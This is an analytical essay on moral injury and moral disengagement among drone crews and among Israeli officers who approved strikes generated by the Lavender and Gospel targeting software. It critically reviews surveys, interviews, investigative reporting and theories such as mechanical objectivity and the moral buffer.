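An operator who works rotating night shifts for a year will probably be under stress even if he never fires a missile. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who keep reliving a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one believes to be wrong. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term in a 1994 book about Vietnam veterans.

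Braun (2026), a psychiatrist who has worked with Israeli soldiers, treats moral injury in *Moral injury in modern warfare* as a condition that clinicians see but not as a diagnosis. He thinks PTSD centres on fear, and moral injury on responsibility and trust. Enemark warns in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that a low rate of PTSD among drone crews doesn't imply a low rate of moral injury, because a person who was never in danger can still feel guilty.

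People can live through a morally troubling event without developing moral injury. Of the 504 Swedish veterans in *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* who reported a morally challenging situation during a deployment, only eight (1.6 per cent) scored above the cut-off for moral injury.

### What the surveys found

Most figures on drone crews are about PTSD. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 operators for the U.S. Air Force in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014). *Drone Personnel* (2017) gives an earlier comparison with pilots of crewed aircraft. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event over the video feed.

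| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American drone operators | PTSD diagnosis in medical records | Under 1% |
| 1,084 drone operators | High-risk score (50 or more out of 85) | 1.6% |
| The same 1,084 operators | Symptoms that match the diagnosis | 4.3% |
| 670 drone operators in an earlier survey | High-risk score | 5% |
| 751 pilots of crewed aircraft | High risk | 1% |
| 715 drone crew with a traumatic event | Symptoms that match the diagnosis | 6.15% |
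| Troops back from deployment | Various | 10–18% |

The rate among the same 1,084 people is 1.6 or 4.3 per cent depending on the measure, so small differences between surveys mean little. The gap between drone crews and returning troops is larger, and the obvious explanation is that nobody was shooting at the drone crews. The gap doesn't show that drone crews minded killing less. The questionnaire that Chappelle and colleagues used has 17 items on symptoms such as bad dreams, irritability and feeling cut off from other people. None is about guilt or shame, so an operator could despise himself for a strike and still get a low score.

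Studies comparing drone crews with other aircrew disagree. Medical records from 2003 to 2011 showed no significant difference in diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, according to *Drone Personnel*. Army Times cites a 2023 literature review that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Kieffer and Stahlman, in *Mental health disorders, behavioral health problems, fatigue*, found that both kinds of pilot had fewer such problems than people in other Air Force jobs. But pilots have a reason to avoid a diagnosis. Tanner Yackley, a former sensor operator, says in the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* that taking common antidepressants put crew members on non-flying status.

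Stress is more common than PTSD among drone crews. In *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2014), about 11 per cent of operators reported high distress, and the main sources of stress were staffing, shifts and long hours. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reports that crews in two Air Force surveys didn't rate killing or images of death among the main causes of their stress. Crews may find it easier to complain to the Air Force about their shifts than about killing. Long hours also mean more time watching the war. Chappelle and colleagues, who counted screen time as exposure to combat, found that operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to have symptoms matching PTSD.

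Fewer surveys cover drone crews outside the American air force. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, studied 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had viewed battlefield scenes, and found average depression and anxiety scores well below the level for a diagnosis. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only watch. This would be the most relevant comparison for moral disengagement, but their review gives no figures for it, and they call part of the evidence preliminary.

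### Which strikes trouble crews

Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, interviewed more than 100 American crew members who had killed people by drone. Nearly three-quarters recalled an emotional reaction to their first kill, and about a third recalled a negative one. Nearly a quarter had felt good and bad about the same strike, typically glad to have helped troops on the ground and sorry to have taken a life. Negative emotions were least common among former fighter and bomber pilots (10 per cent) and more common among people who had never flown or deployed before (37 per cent). All the interviewees rejected the comparison with video games. Campo had no comparison group, so his figures can't show whether drone crews react more or less strongly than other people who kill in war.

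Harm to civilians is the best-supported predictor of distress. In the 2019 survey, crew members were more likely to have symptoms of PTSD if they had more often watched enemy forces kill bystanders, or had more often felt partly responsible when bystanders were hurt. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) leaves "by enemy forces" out of its summary, but the phrase matters because a person who watches someone else commit a murder may feel horror without guilt. The finding about responsibility is closer to moral injury, but the survey took place after the events, and people who are already unwell may blame themselves more.

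Most evidence about long observation comes from crews' own accounts. WRVO (2011) reported that operators may stare at the same piece of ground for days or even months, see people with their families, and then be ordered to shoot. Yackley described watching a man play with his children, hug his wife and feed his goats, then walk to another compound and build a bomb. But when researchers interviewed 74 American crew members, they found that worse reactions were linked only to civilian casualties and damage to property, not to familiarity with the target. A sample of that size could miss a modest effect, though it would probably reveal a very large one.

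Crews also see what their missiles do. Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, said that after his first strike he watched a man bleed to death and slowly turn the same colour as the ground on the infrared picture. Yackley, by contrast, said the aftermath of strikes affected him less than what people on the ground did to one another.

### Bandura and Lee

In his 2017 article on drones, Bandura thought pilots "switch their moral control off and on" as they move between killing at work and family life at home, and that the switching was itself a major source of stress. He also thought close-up video of the dead explained their distress better than the heavy workload the Air Force blamed.

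He admitted that secrecy left little information about how the pilots think, and inferred the switching from their behaviour. Dahl and Waltzer's objection applies here, because an operator who believes a strike is right can fire at noon and help his daughter with her homework at six without disengaging morally.

Peter Lee, who studies military ethics at the University of Portsmouth, objected that Bandura had described one narrow use of drones. *Drone crews and moral engagement* (Lee, 2017) drew on interviews with 72 members of Britain's Reaper drone community and on strikes Lee had watched during the campaign against Islamic State. These crews worked under a policy of no civilian casualties and had regularly refused shots that might kill civilians. Refusing sometimes meant watching while allied soldiers stayed under fire. One pilot described following a man for weeks, learning when he ate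 and watching him play with his children. After the strike, the crew kept watching and saw someone bring the body to his wife and children. Lee argued that such crews suffer because they are morally engaged.

Bandura (2017) replied in *Moral disengagement revisited* that Lee had mistaken his argument for an attack on the legitimacy of drone warfare. He repeated that soldiers engage their morality in the mission but disengage it from the killing. He agreed that the British crews faced a dilemma in which either choice could cause guilt, because firing would break the rule that protects civilians and holding fire would break a soldier's duty to comrades.

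This concedes a good deal to Lee, because someone who feels guilty whichever way he decides still applies both standards to himself. Bandura's claim could still hold for operators who feel no guilt about killing, but he needs evidence that they would have felt guilty without the mechanisms, and neither of his articles provides any.

Lee and Bandura also disagreed about a sensor operator who called Islamic State "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against", because its members executed gay men and enslaved and raped Yazidi women. Lee thought this was a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura called it "subhumanisation". But the operator was blaming these men for what they had done, and people blame only those they think capable of choosing otherwise. His remark fits the finding by Rai, Valdesolo and Graham that people who harm someone for moral reasons don't need to see the victim as less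 than human.

### Does guilt show that conscience was working?

An operator who had morally disengaged from a strike, completely and permanently, wouldn't condemn himself for it. Some operators do condemn themselves, so they either never disengaged, disengaged only partly, or did so only for a time. Lee's interviews are good evidence against the idea that a screen makes killing feel like a game.

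They are weaker evidence that guilt holds crews back. On Bryant's fourth strike, his crew followed five men who were carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited until they were asleep, and killed them. Enemark quotes Bryant later calling this "cowardly murder". Bryant may have thought so that night and taken part anyway, or he may have come to think so only afterwards, in which case we can infer little from his guilt about his conscience at the time of the strike. One of Campo's interviewees said he wouldn't choose to strike again but would do it if required. Hijazi and colleagues suggest that operators may comply in the moment and feel guilty once they are away from the chain of command and have time to think.

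Killing may lead people to kill more. Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, describes an experiment by Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff in which students believed they were exterminating bugs. According to Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?*, a figure from a psychology textbook, those who first killed five bugs went on to kill more to justify what they had done. They may also have got used to killing.

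Strikes that crews prevented are better evidence of restraint. Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees told him about an order to strike that "did not feel right". They asked questions, worked out for themselves what was happening on the ground, and recommended or demanded an alternative to an immediate attack. All of them believed that civilians or their property would otherwise have been harmed. Another 4 per cent of the interviewees disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, half of them without telling anyone. These are the crews' own recollections, and people like to remember having been careful. In some of the British refusals, crews may also have been obeying a strict rule, which helps civilians but isn't proof of conscience.

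Operators can also feel guilty about some deaths and not others. Bandura notes that pilots weren't distraught over killing combatants when they thought the killing justified. An operator may therefore grieve for a child and never ask whether the men killed with the child were militants. If staff record those men as enemies because of their age and sex, as they did after Uruzgan, even an honest operator capable of remorse has no reason to feel guilty about their deaths.

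Some of the distress among drone crews comes from watching others kill. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes a British sensor operator who watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it. He might well suffer moral injury from failing to prevent a death, but that wouldn't show how he felt about the missiles he guided.

Finally, the people who answer surveys aren't a random sample of those who have killed by drone. An Air Force researcher told WRVO that the service tries to recruit well-adjusted "family people", and Bandura reports that pilots were leaving in large numbers. About half of those invited answered the survey by Chappelle and colleagues, but only 27 per cent in the special operations command did. The surveys understate distress if the most troubled crew members had left or kept quiet, but exaggerate it if troubled crew members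 were keener to answer. They may also undercount people who feel nothing, who may see no reason to fill in a questionnaire about their feelings.

### Weeks of video, or a line on a list

Enemark argues that distance makes killing easier only if it also reduces what the killer perceives. Bomber crews in the Second World War knew they were killing civilians, but from high altitude they could avoid feeling it. A drone operator is much further away but sees much more. *The Distance Paradox*, on Britain's Reaper crews, describes this visual intimacy as "re-humanising" the target.

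The ladybird experiments suggest that a camera restores only part of the closeness, because the remote students could see and hear the machine and still felt further from the insects. An analyst who approves names on a list may have no video at all, only an identifier, a score and an address. The experiments could test this situation with a third group, who would tick numbers on a list without ever seeing the insects. If felt distance works as Katz and colleagues think, these students should feel less bad than the students with a video link, and they might kill more.

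Watching also gives people information, as it did the screeners at Uruzgan. Campo's 22 interviewees intervened because something about the situation seemed wrong to them. An analyst who approves a strike they would have refused may have the same conscience but less information.

Staff distress would be a poor guide to whether such strikes are right, because an analyst who never learns who died has little to feel guilty about, whether he chose well or badly. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) lists moral injury separately from post-traumatic stress and burnout among the conditions the Pentagon would have to assess in both operators and analysts. Researchers could compare analysts who watched their targets with those who worked only from data, and ask both groups whether they had ever objected to a strike.

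Soldiers can suffer moral injury without seeing the target. Braun thinks distance and divided responsibility change how they experience it, and some Israeli officers who worked with machine-generated targets have expressed regret. But an analyst may learn months later, from a news report, that a family was in one of the houses he approved as targets. By then he may have approved hundreds and not remember the file.

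## 2023 to 2025: what Israeli officers said about the Gospel and Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers described the army's targeting software to Yuval Abraham, a journalist for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. One recalled personally authorising the bombing of "hundreds" of private homes in Gaza. Abraham published their accounts in *‘Lavender’* in April 2024 and shared them with the Guardian. The army denies much of what the officers said, but no other public source describes in such detail how people approve strikes on targets that software has picked out.

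The army had called up all six after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted some 240. The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), an interview with Abraham, adds that they all worked in the intelligence directorate and had used programs like Lavender.

### Three systems and the order behind them

The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings as targets. Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence described it in Abraham's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023). They said the targets it recommends include private homes where suspected militants live. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza, but its AI produced 100 a day in 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, the army attacked 15,000 targets,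 or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in its 2021 campaign.

According to the six officers, Lavender gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have in common, then looks for the same features in everyone else. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

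"Where's Daddy?" tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered his family's home. Whoever chose the name presumably expected children to be there.

The army relied on these systems because it had changed its definition of a "human target". The term used to mean a senior commander, whom the army was prepared to bomb at home even with civilians around him. After 7 October the army applied it to every member of the two groups' military wings. For each man, officers had to establish that he was a member, where he lived, how he communicated and when he was at home. They could do this by hand for a few dozen commanders, but not for tens of thousands of junior fighters.

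### One name, from score to strike

The officers said Lavender sometimes marked people because they used a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas fighter. They said it also sometimes marked civil defence workers because they communicated in similar ways to militants.

The man scores 78, below the cutoff of 85. The army has run short of targets, so officers lower the cutoff to 75, which makes him a target.

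An officer spends about 20 seconds on each target Lavender marks, listening for a man's voice. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice would mean that Lavender had made a mistake. The check can therefore catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. Before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

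Someone copies the man's name into "Where's Daddy?" along with hundreds of others. Staff choose an unguided bomb, because the army is saving its more expensive ones for more important people. The bomb will destroy his whole building, which has only three floors. Software uses pre-war records to estimate how many civilians are inside, and the estimate is below the limit for junior militants.

+972 Magazine describes a strike in which the tracking software showed the target at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. In the meantime, he had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

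In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to phone calls by victims' relatives to find out who had died. The officers said the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time. The civil defence worker's file would therefore end with an air force report that the building had been destroyed.

### Thirty-seven thousand names

The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand, chosen at random, and found that 90 per cent had ties to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the error rate held for the whole list, and one officer reviewed every name at the reported pace:

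wrongly marked people = 37,000 × 10% = 3,700

time to review the list = 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

The 10 per cent is the share of marked people whom Lavender got wrong, which is more useful to an officer than the false-alarm rate the NSA calculated for SKYNET. But the figure is rough. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone could put the true number of wrong names between about 2,400 and 5,000. The rate would rise whenever officers lowered the cutoff. It also depends on whom the checkers counted as Hamas. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, so checkers who used the same loose definition would have missed some of the mistakes.

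The army didn't bomb everyone on the list, so the 3,700 is not a count of deaths. It may also leave out a common kind of error. B., a senior officer, said that most mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else. The sample apparently tested whether the named man was linked to Hamas, not who was carrying his phone.

Judging from the 206 hours, a better check would have taken the army little time. A hundred officers could have spent ten minutes on every name and finished in about eight working days. Ten minutes may not be enough to prove that somebody is a militant, but it would often be enough to notice that he works for the civil defence. One officer defended the short check by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", but this was true only at the pace the army had chosen.

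### The machine, the orders and the average

Several of the officers' statements sound like displacement of responsibility. They said they treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision", and that the army in effect asked them to treat it as an order. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He also said the machine's coldness made the work easier, but that describes how he felt rather than who was responsible.

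Lavender had no authority over anyone until the army adopted its lists. An officer who says he treated a score as an order is therefore also saying that his superiors told him to treat it as one. He could also have displaced responsibility onto them if people had drawn up the list by hand.

The measured error rate gave officers an excuse that a handmade list usually doesn't provide. One source said that even when you didn't know whether the machine was right about someone, "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it." The 90 per cent accuracy figure describes the whole list. An officer who relies on it can approve a hundred names, expecting about ten to be wrong, without asking whether any particular man is one of them.

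The officers also described pressure for more targets. Their superiors "really shouted at us", B. said, and on days without enough high-scoring people they attacked at a lower threshold. A source who had worked in the army's target-production division told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated. This pressure resembles the body count in Vietnam, which Kelman and Hamilton treated as a form of authorization, though it is not one of Bandura's mechanisms. Lavender made the pressure easier to give in to, because an officer could add targets by lowering the cutoff instead of finding evidence against each additional man by hand.

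### "Garbage targets" and uncounted dead

The officer who coined the phrase "garbage targets" meant that these men had little military value, although the phrase sounds dehumanizing. The officer was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill one of them, but found such strikes "more ethical" than toppling high-rises for deterrence. This is an advantageous comparison, and an odd one, since the officer described the high-rises as evacuated, while the houses often had families in them.

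Another officer, C., was more openly contemptuous: "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". The cheap bombs brought down the whole house, so a target's family and neighbours were in more danger when the army valued him less.

Abandoning the checks after strikes is a clear case of distortion of consequences. "You don't know exactly how many you killed, and who you killed," one source said. Nobody had to deny or minimise the deaths, because nobody had counted them. Without the checks, the army also couldn't learn from its strikes. If Lavender's accuracy had fallen to 70 per cent by November, the army would not have found out from reports that buildings had collapsed.

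### Blaming Hamas

In its replies to both investigations, the army said that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians and uses those civilians as human shields. The officers partly agreed. According to +972 Magazine, they said that Hamas deliberately runs its tunnels under hospitals and schools, and that its militants travel in ambulances. Two of the earlier sources said Hamas's leaders understood that they gained legitimacy when Israel harmed civilians.

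Several officers said that in the strikes on junior militants, the army chose to attack them in homes where no military activity was taking place, partly because its surveillance could easily link each person to a house. This differs from the case of a fighter who fires a rocket from a schoolyard. He helps to create the danger to the children inside, and an army that needs to stop the rocket has few good choices. A man asleep beside his children isn't using them as a shield if the army could have attacked him elsewhere that afternoon. One of the earlier sources, who was critical of the practice, compared it to Palestinians bombing Israeli soldiers' family homes when the soldiers were home for the weekend.

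The army's statement can therefore be true of Hamas and still not explain these deaths. Attribution of blame is most persuasive when it extends a fact about some strikes to others. The software doesn't seem to have strengthened this mechanism, since Israeli officials blamed Hamas for civilian deaths long before Lavender existed, but it did increase the number of strikes on homes, where the army's claim fits least well.

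### Deaths accepted knowingly

Some of the statements don't fit the idea of disengagement. "Nothing happens by accident," said one source in the 2023 investigation. The source said that when a three-year-old girl died in her home, somebody in the army had decided that killing her was "a price worth paying" to hit another target. The source didn't blame the girl's family or a machine, or pretend that the army hadn't known. It is unclear from the remark whether the person who approved the strike believed it was justified or simply didn't care about the girl.

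This source also said the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". An officer in the 2024 investigation said the model that produced these numbers "was not connected to reality". In both accounts, the file contained an estimate of collateral deaths, so approving a strike meant accepting the estimated deaths, whether or not the number was right.

D., another of the six, thought the policy was so permissive that it "had an element of revenge". A. also used the word "revenge" to describe the mood in the army. Nobody had told D. that revenge was the goal. Someone who wants revenge may not feel that he is breaking a moral standard.

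B. remembered a strike on a battalion commander that he and his colleagues knew would kill more than 100 civilians. "It crosses some red line," he said. If he felt that at the time, he was, like Private Meadlo at My Lai, taking part in something he condemned.

Abraham told The New Yorker that some lower-ranking officers found the check for a man's voice so outrageous that they examined the targets more closely than the rules required. They used the same software under the same policy as everyone else, so the software didn't prevent closer checks, though it let officers work without them.

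### A database, according to the army

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published their fullest answer in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) call Lavender a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence, and say that nobody may treat a person as a target only because the database lists him. The table compares the officers' accounts with the IDF's statements, including their earlier reply to the Guardian.

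| Step | What officers described | What the army says it requires or does |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a militant | A check of about 20 seconds that the person was male | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorised officer approves |
| Weighing civilian deaths | One limit for all junior militants, with automatic estimates | A separate assessment for each strike, never by category |
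| Choosing a bomb | Unguided bombs for junior militants, to save better ones | A munition suited to the building and the civilians nearby |
| Confirming he is there | Sometimes no check in the hours before the strike | All feasible precautions |
| Afterwards | No count of the dead for junior militants | Thorough examination of exceptional incidents |

Lawyers have tried to reconcile the two accounts, for example in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Much of the contradiction disappears if the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what happened under pressure. An officer can listen to a voice for 20 seconds and count that as the independent examination that a rule requires. The army also denies that its software selects targets autonomously, but the officers didn't claim that it does. They said that a person approved the names and hardly looked at them.

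The IDF told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he added that people make the final decisions. He didn't call the system Lavender, but the army's denial covers any such system. The Conversation points out that the army had earlier described its 2021 campaign in Gaza as the first "AI war".

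The army's statement that it never weighs civilian deaths by category is also hard to believe, because The New York Times found an order that set a limit on civilian deaths for a category of targets. Arab News quotes Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who objected to such limits: "You can't just set a tolerable number for a category of targets."

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender breaches humanitarian law. If Lavender is only a database, that conclusion would have to rest on how officers used it.

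### A classified count and a film

In August 2025, Abraham and Emma Graham-Harrison of the Guardian reported on a classified army database. According to Common Dreams, the database shows that by May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants in Gaza, which would mean that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The true share may be lower if the army failed to identify some of the fighters it killed. The count covers every kind of attack, so it doesn't measure Lavender's accuracy. But even if all 8,900 had been on Lavender's list, they would make up less than a quarter of the 37,000 people on it.

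The largest body of new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that opened at the Venice film festival in September 2026. *被指控“叛国”的以色列导演，拍到了什么？* (徐, 2026), a Chinese magazine article about the directors, reports that the film interviews 24 witnesses from the army and intelligence services and disguises their faces and voices. The witnesses describe a program that studies how known Hamas members use their phones, then searches tens of thousands of monitored phones for similar patterns. They say the army attacked the owners of matching phones at night. Their account agrees with what the six officers had said.

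"NAZA" is the army's abbreviation for civilians it expects a strike to kill. One source said commanders had approved an expected 500 civilian deaths in an operation to kill a single Hamas member. The officers who wrote the abbreviation in a file knew what it meant, but the public doesn't, which makes it a stronger euphemism than "collateral damage".

The army denied the film's contents, and Israel's culture minister said he would strip the directors of their citizenship for treason. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* notes that Israeli officials condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. Al-Monitor's *Gaza documentary sparks political storm in Israel* (2026) describes a mural of the directors with red targets beside them and "TRAITORS" on their faces. The directors have since left the country after threats, according to Ramón's *Yuval Abraham, director de 'NAZA'* (2026).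 The activist site Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments.

A more specific criticism comes from HonestReporting, a group that challenges what it sees as media bias against Israel. In *The Real “NAZA”*, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the directors of selectively cutting remarks by Israel's president and making unsubstantiated allegations. These objections to the film's editing and wider claims don't refute what the witnesses say about the software.

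### How far to trust the officers

The officers are anonymous because they could go to prison for talking, so outsiders can't check whether they held the jobs they describe. Because the film disguises its witnesses, it is also unclear whether any of the 24 are among the original six. Most of the testimony comes through Abraham. He says most of the six chose him because they had criticisms of their own and knew he was critical of the army. Officers who thought the system worked well had less reason to call him, although one of the six defended relying on Lavender for junior targets. The military censor also had to approve the article, and Israeli law forbids journalists to reveal what the censor removed.

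The officers don't always agree. E. said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two. But the sources said that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and Abraham told The New Yorker that such strikes were extremely common for two months. If E. is right, officers bombed most of these men while Lavender was still supposed to be an aid to human analysts.

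Independent evidence supports some of what the officers said. The New York Times, which interviewed far more people, found similar casualty limits and similarly crude estimates of how many people were in a house. United Nations figures show that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families, which fits a policy of bombing homes. No comparable evidence confirms the 20-second reviews or the 10 per cent error rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, concludes that the evidence suggests the purpose was speed rather than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The army could settle whether reviews took 20 seconds by releasing records of how long officers kept each file open, if the software logged it.

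The officers also gave this testimony after the fact, and an officer who helped to kill families has a reason to say that the machine decided and he only stamped the result. "Zero added value as a human" may describe B.'s job accurately. It may also be displacement of responsibility that began only in the interview, in which case it isn't evidence of what he thought as he approved the names. Some officers checked more than they were required to, so it was possible to do more than stamp the results.

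Statements that make the speaker look worse are more credible than those that shift blame. One man said that he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking systems "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He said it had made sense to him then but seemed a serious decision in retrospect, which suggests that he had felt little responsibility when he added the names. The officer who admitted authorising hundreds of bombings is similarly credible.

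Falter and Colneric (2024), a whistleblowers' advocate and a former judge of the European Court of Justice, treat the six as whistleblowers. The six took some risk by speaking, and may well have done so out of conscience. But B. said he spoke partly because he thought the killing would help Hamas recruit and make Israelis less safe. The officer who had helped to bomb the two families with children told Abraham, "I feel better. I know that it doesn't only stay with me." He was both confessing and sharing the burden with everyone who would read about it, and neither motive makes his account false.

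### Commanders' policy or software?

Many experts think the software gets too much of the blame. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says the technology is a problem, but so is how people use it, and "those are human decisions". The technology journalist Brian Merchant argues that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted. Fortune (2024) argues that letting a machine decide is itself a human decision.

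The order of events supports them. The army decided to make every junior militant a target, and then needed software to find them. It had used the Gospel in 2021 without killing on anything like this scale. In the first five days of the war in 2023, before the army had approved automatic use of Lavender, it bombed 2,687 targets. It classed half of them as "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings, which earlier sources said it attacked mainly to put pressure on civilians. On 9 October the army's spokesman said, "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Officers didn't need a score for the strikes described in +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*. They knew only roughly where a target was underground, and attacked a radius of tens or even hundreds of metres, collapsing several apartment buildings.

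B. also said that after the first week, the army reduced the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant from 15 to five. This "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers couldn't bomb a house while the whole family was at home. Commanders later raised the limit again. The changes to the limit are the most likely reason that attacks became harder and then easier, because B.'s unit was presumably using much the same software in both periods and its members were still grieving for people they had lost on 7 October.

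But the software mattered too, because the order to target every junior militant would have had little effect if officers could have located only a few dozen of them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the intention came from Israel's leaders, that AI made the scale possible, and that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The last point concerns moral justification, because an order to bomb a neighbourhood might have troubled an officer who was willing to approve its houses one at a time, each with a name, a score and an estimate below the limit. None of the officers said that this had reassured them, but C. said that if an attack fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", because another 36,000 were waiting.

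## 2024 to 2026: does a machine's apparent objectivity make killing easier to approve?

B., the senior officer who described himself as a stamp of approval for Lavender's targets, told Yuval Abraham, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He said he had more trust in a statistical mechanism "than a soldier who lost a friend two ...", and that everyone around him, himself included, had lost people on 7 October.

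B. claims that the machine judges better than a grieving person and that its judgement relieves the person who approves the strike. Both claims imply that officers will approve more of what the machine recommends, but for different reasons. An officer who relies on the machine because he thinks it is accurate should become more careful if he learns that it isn't, but one who relies on it because it eases the burden of deciding may keep approving strikes even when he knows that it adds nothing.

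### What B. may have meant

The remark became famous in a shortened form. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System 'Lavender' to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, which summarises the Guardian's report, starts the quotation at B.'s comment on the scale of the bombing. In the longer version Abraham published, B. first says of the system, "It has proven itself." He seems to have trusted Lavender because of its record, and his relief may have followed from that trust. If so, he was convinced, perhaps wrongly, that the system worked, rather than morally disengaged.

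In a 2024 essay, the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at an American university, reads the remark differently. It argues that alienation from the causes and consequences of our actions dulls the conscience, and that Lavender seemed to relieve officers of their decisions. B.'s words fit this reading too, though "easier" could also just mean less work.

The claim that Lavender judged better than grieving soldiers is hard to assess, because nobody has published how often such soldiers pick the wrong man. The comparison also leaves out the cutoff score and the casualty limits, which grieving people had set. People can use a ranking made without anger to carry out an angry policy. B.'s remark that "everything was statistical, everything was neat" describes the procedure and doesn't show that the names were right.

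### Porter on numbers that replace judgement

People trusted impersonal procedures long before they had computers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter asked why officials came to rely on calculation. He took the term "mechanical objectivity" from the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. It means following fixed rules so that personal judgement can't affect the result. A result can be objective in this sense and still be false, because the rules only ensure that anyone who follows them gets the same answer.

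Porter found that officials adopt such rules when they face distrust from outsiders, and he called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". British actuaries in the nineteenth century had enough standing to tell Parliament that no formula could replace their expertise. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers had powerful opponents, and in the twentieth century it developed increasingly strict methods for calculating the costs and benefits of dams.

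This is close to displacement of responsibility, with a rule as the authority. But Porter's officials were mainly protecting themselves from critics, whereas moral disengagement protects people from guilt. An engineer could cite his figures to Congress and still feel guilty about the farms the dam would flood.

In Porter's account, the Corps published its calculations, and opponents could attack them. That openness gave outsiders a reason to accept the results. Nobody outside the Israeli army can recalculate a man's rating in Lavender, so outsiders don't have that reason to accept the score, even though it looks like the result of an impersonal rule.

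### Cummings and the cartoon dog

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy pilot, applied a similar idea to weapons software. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) deals with weapons that need human input only when their goal changes. Her example was the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight with a mouse click.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gave a fuller account of the *moral buffer*. This is something placed between a person and the harm they cause, such as a software interface, that lessens their sense of having caused it. She distinguished it from Bandura's moral disengagement, which takes place in the person. The buffer is an object or procedure that can make disengagement easier without guaranteeing it.

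Her best-known example is a program for planning missile strikes that had a happy cartoon dog as its help feature. The user would probably be a mid-career officer with the authority to choose weapons and targets, and Cummings thought such a cheerful picture could make him feel detached from the deaths he was planning. She considered the objection that the dog might reduce his stress, but answered that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to do that. The program ran on Microsoft Excel, which then offered cartoon animals as helpers, so the designers may simply have left the dog in. Cummings didn't test whether it affected anyone.

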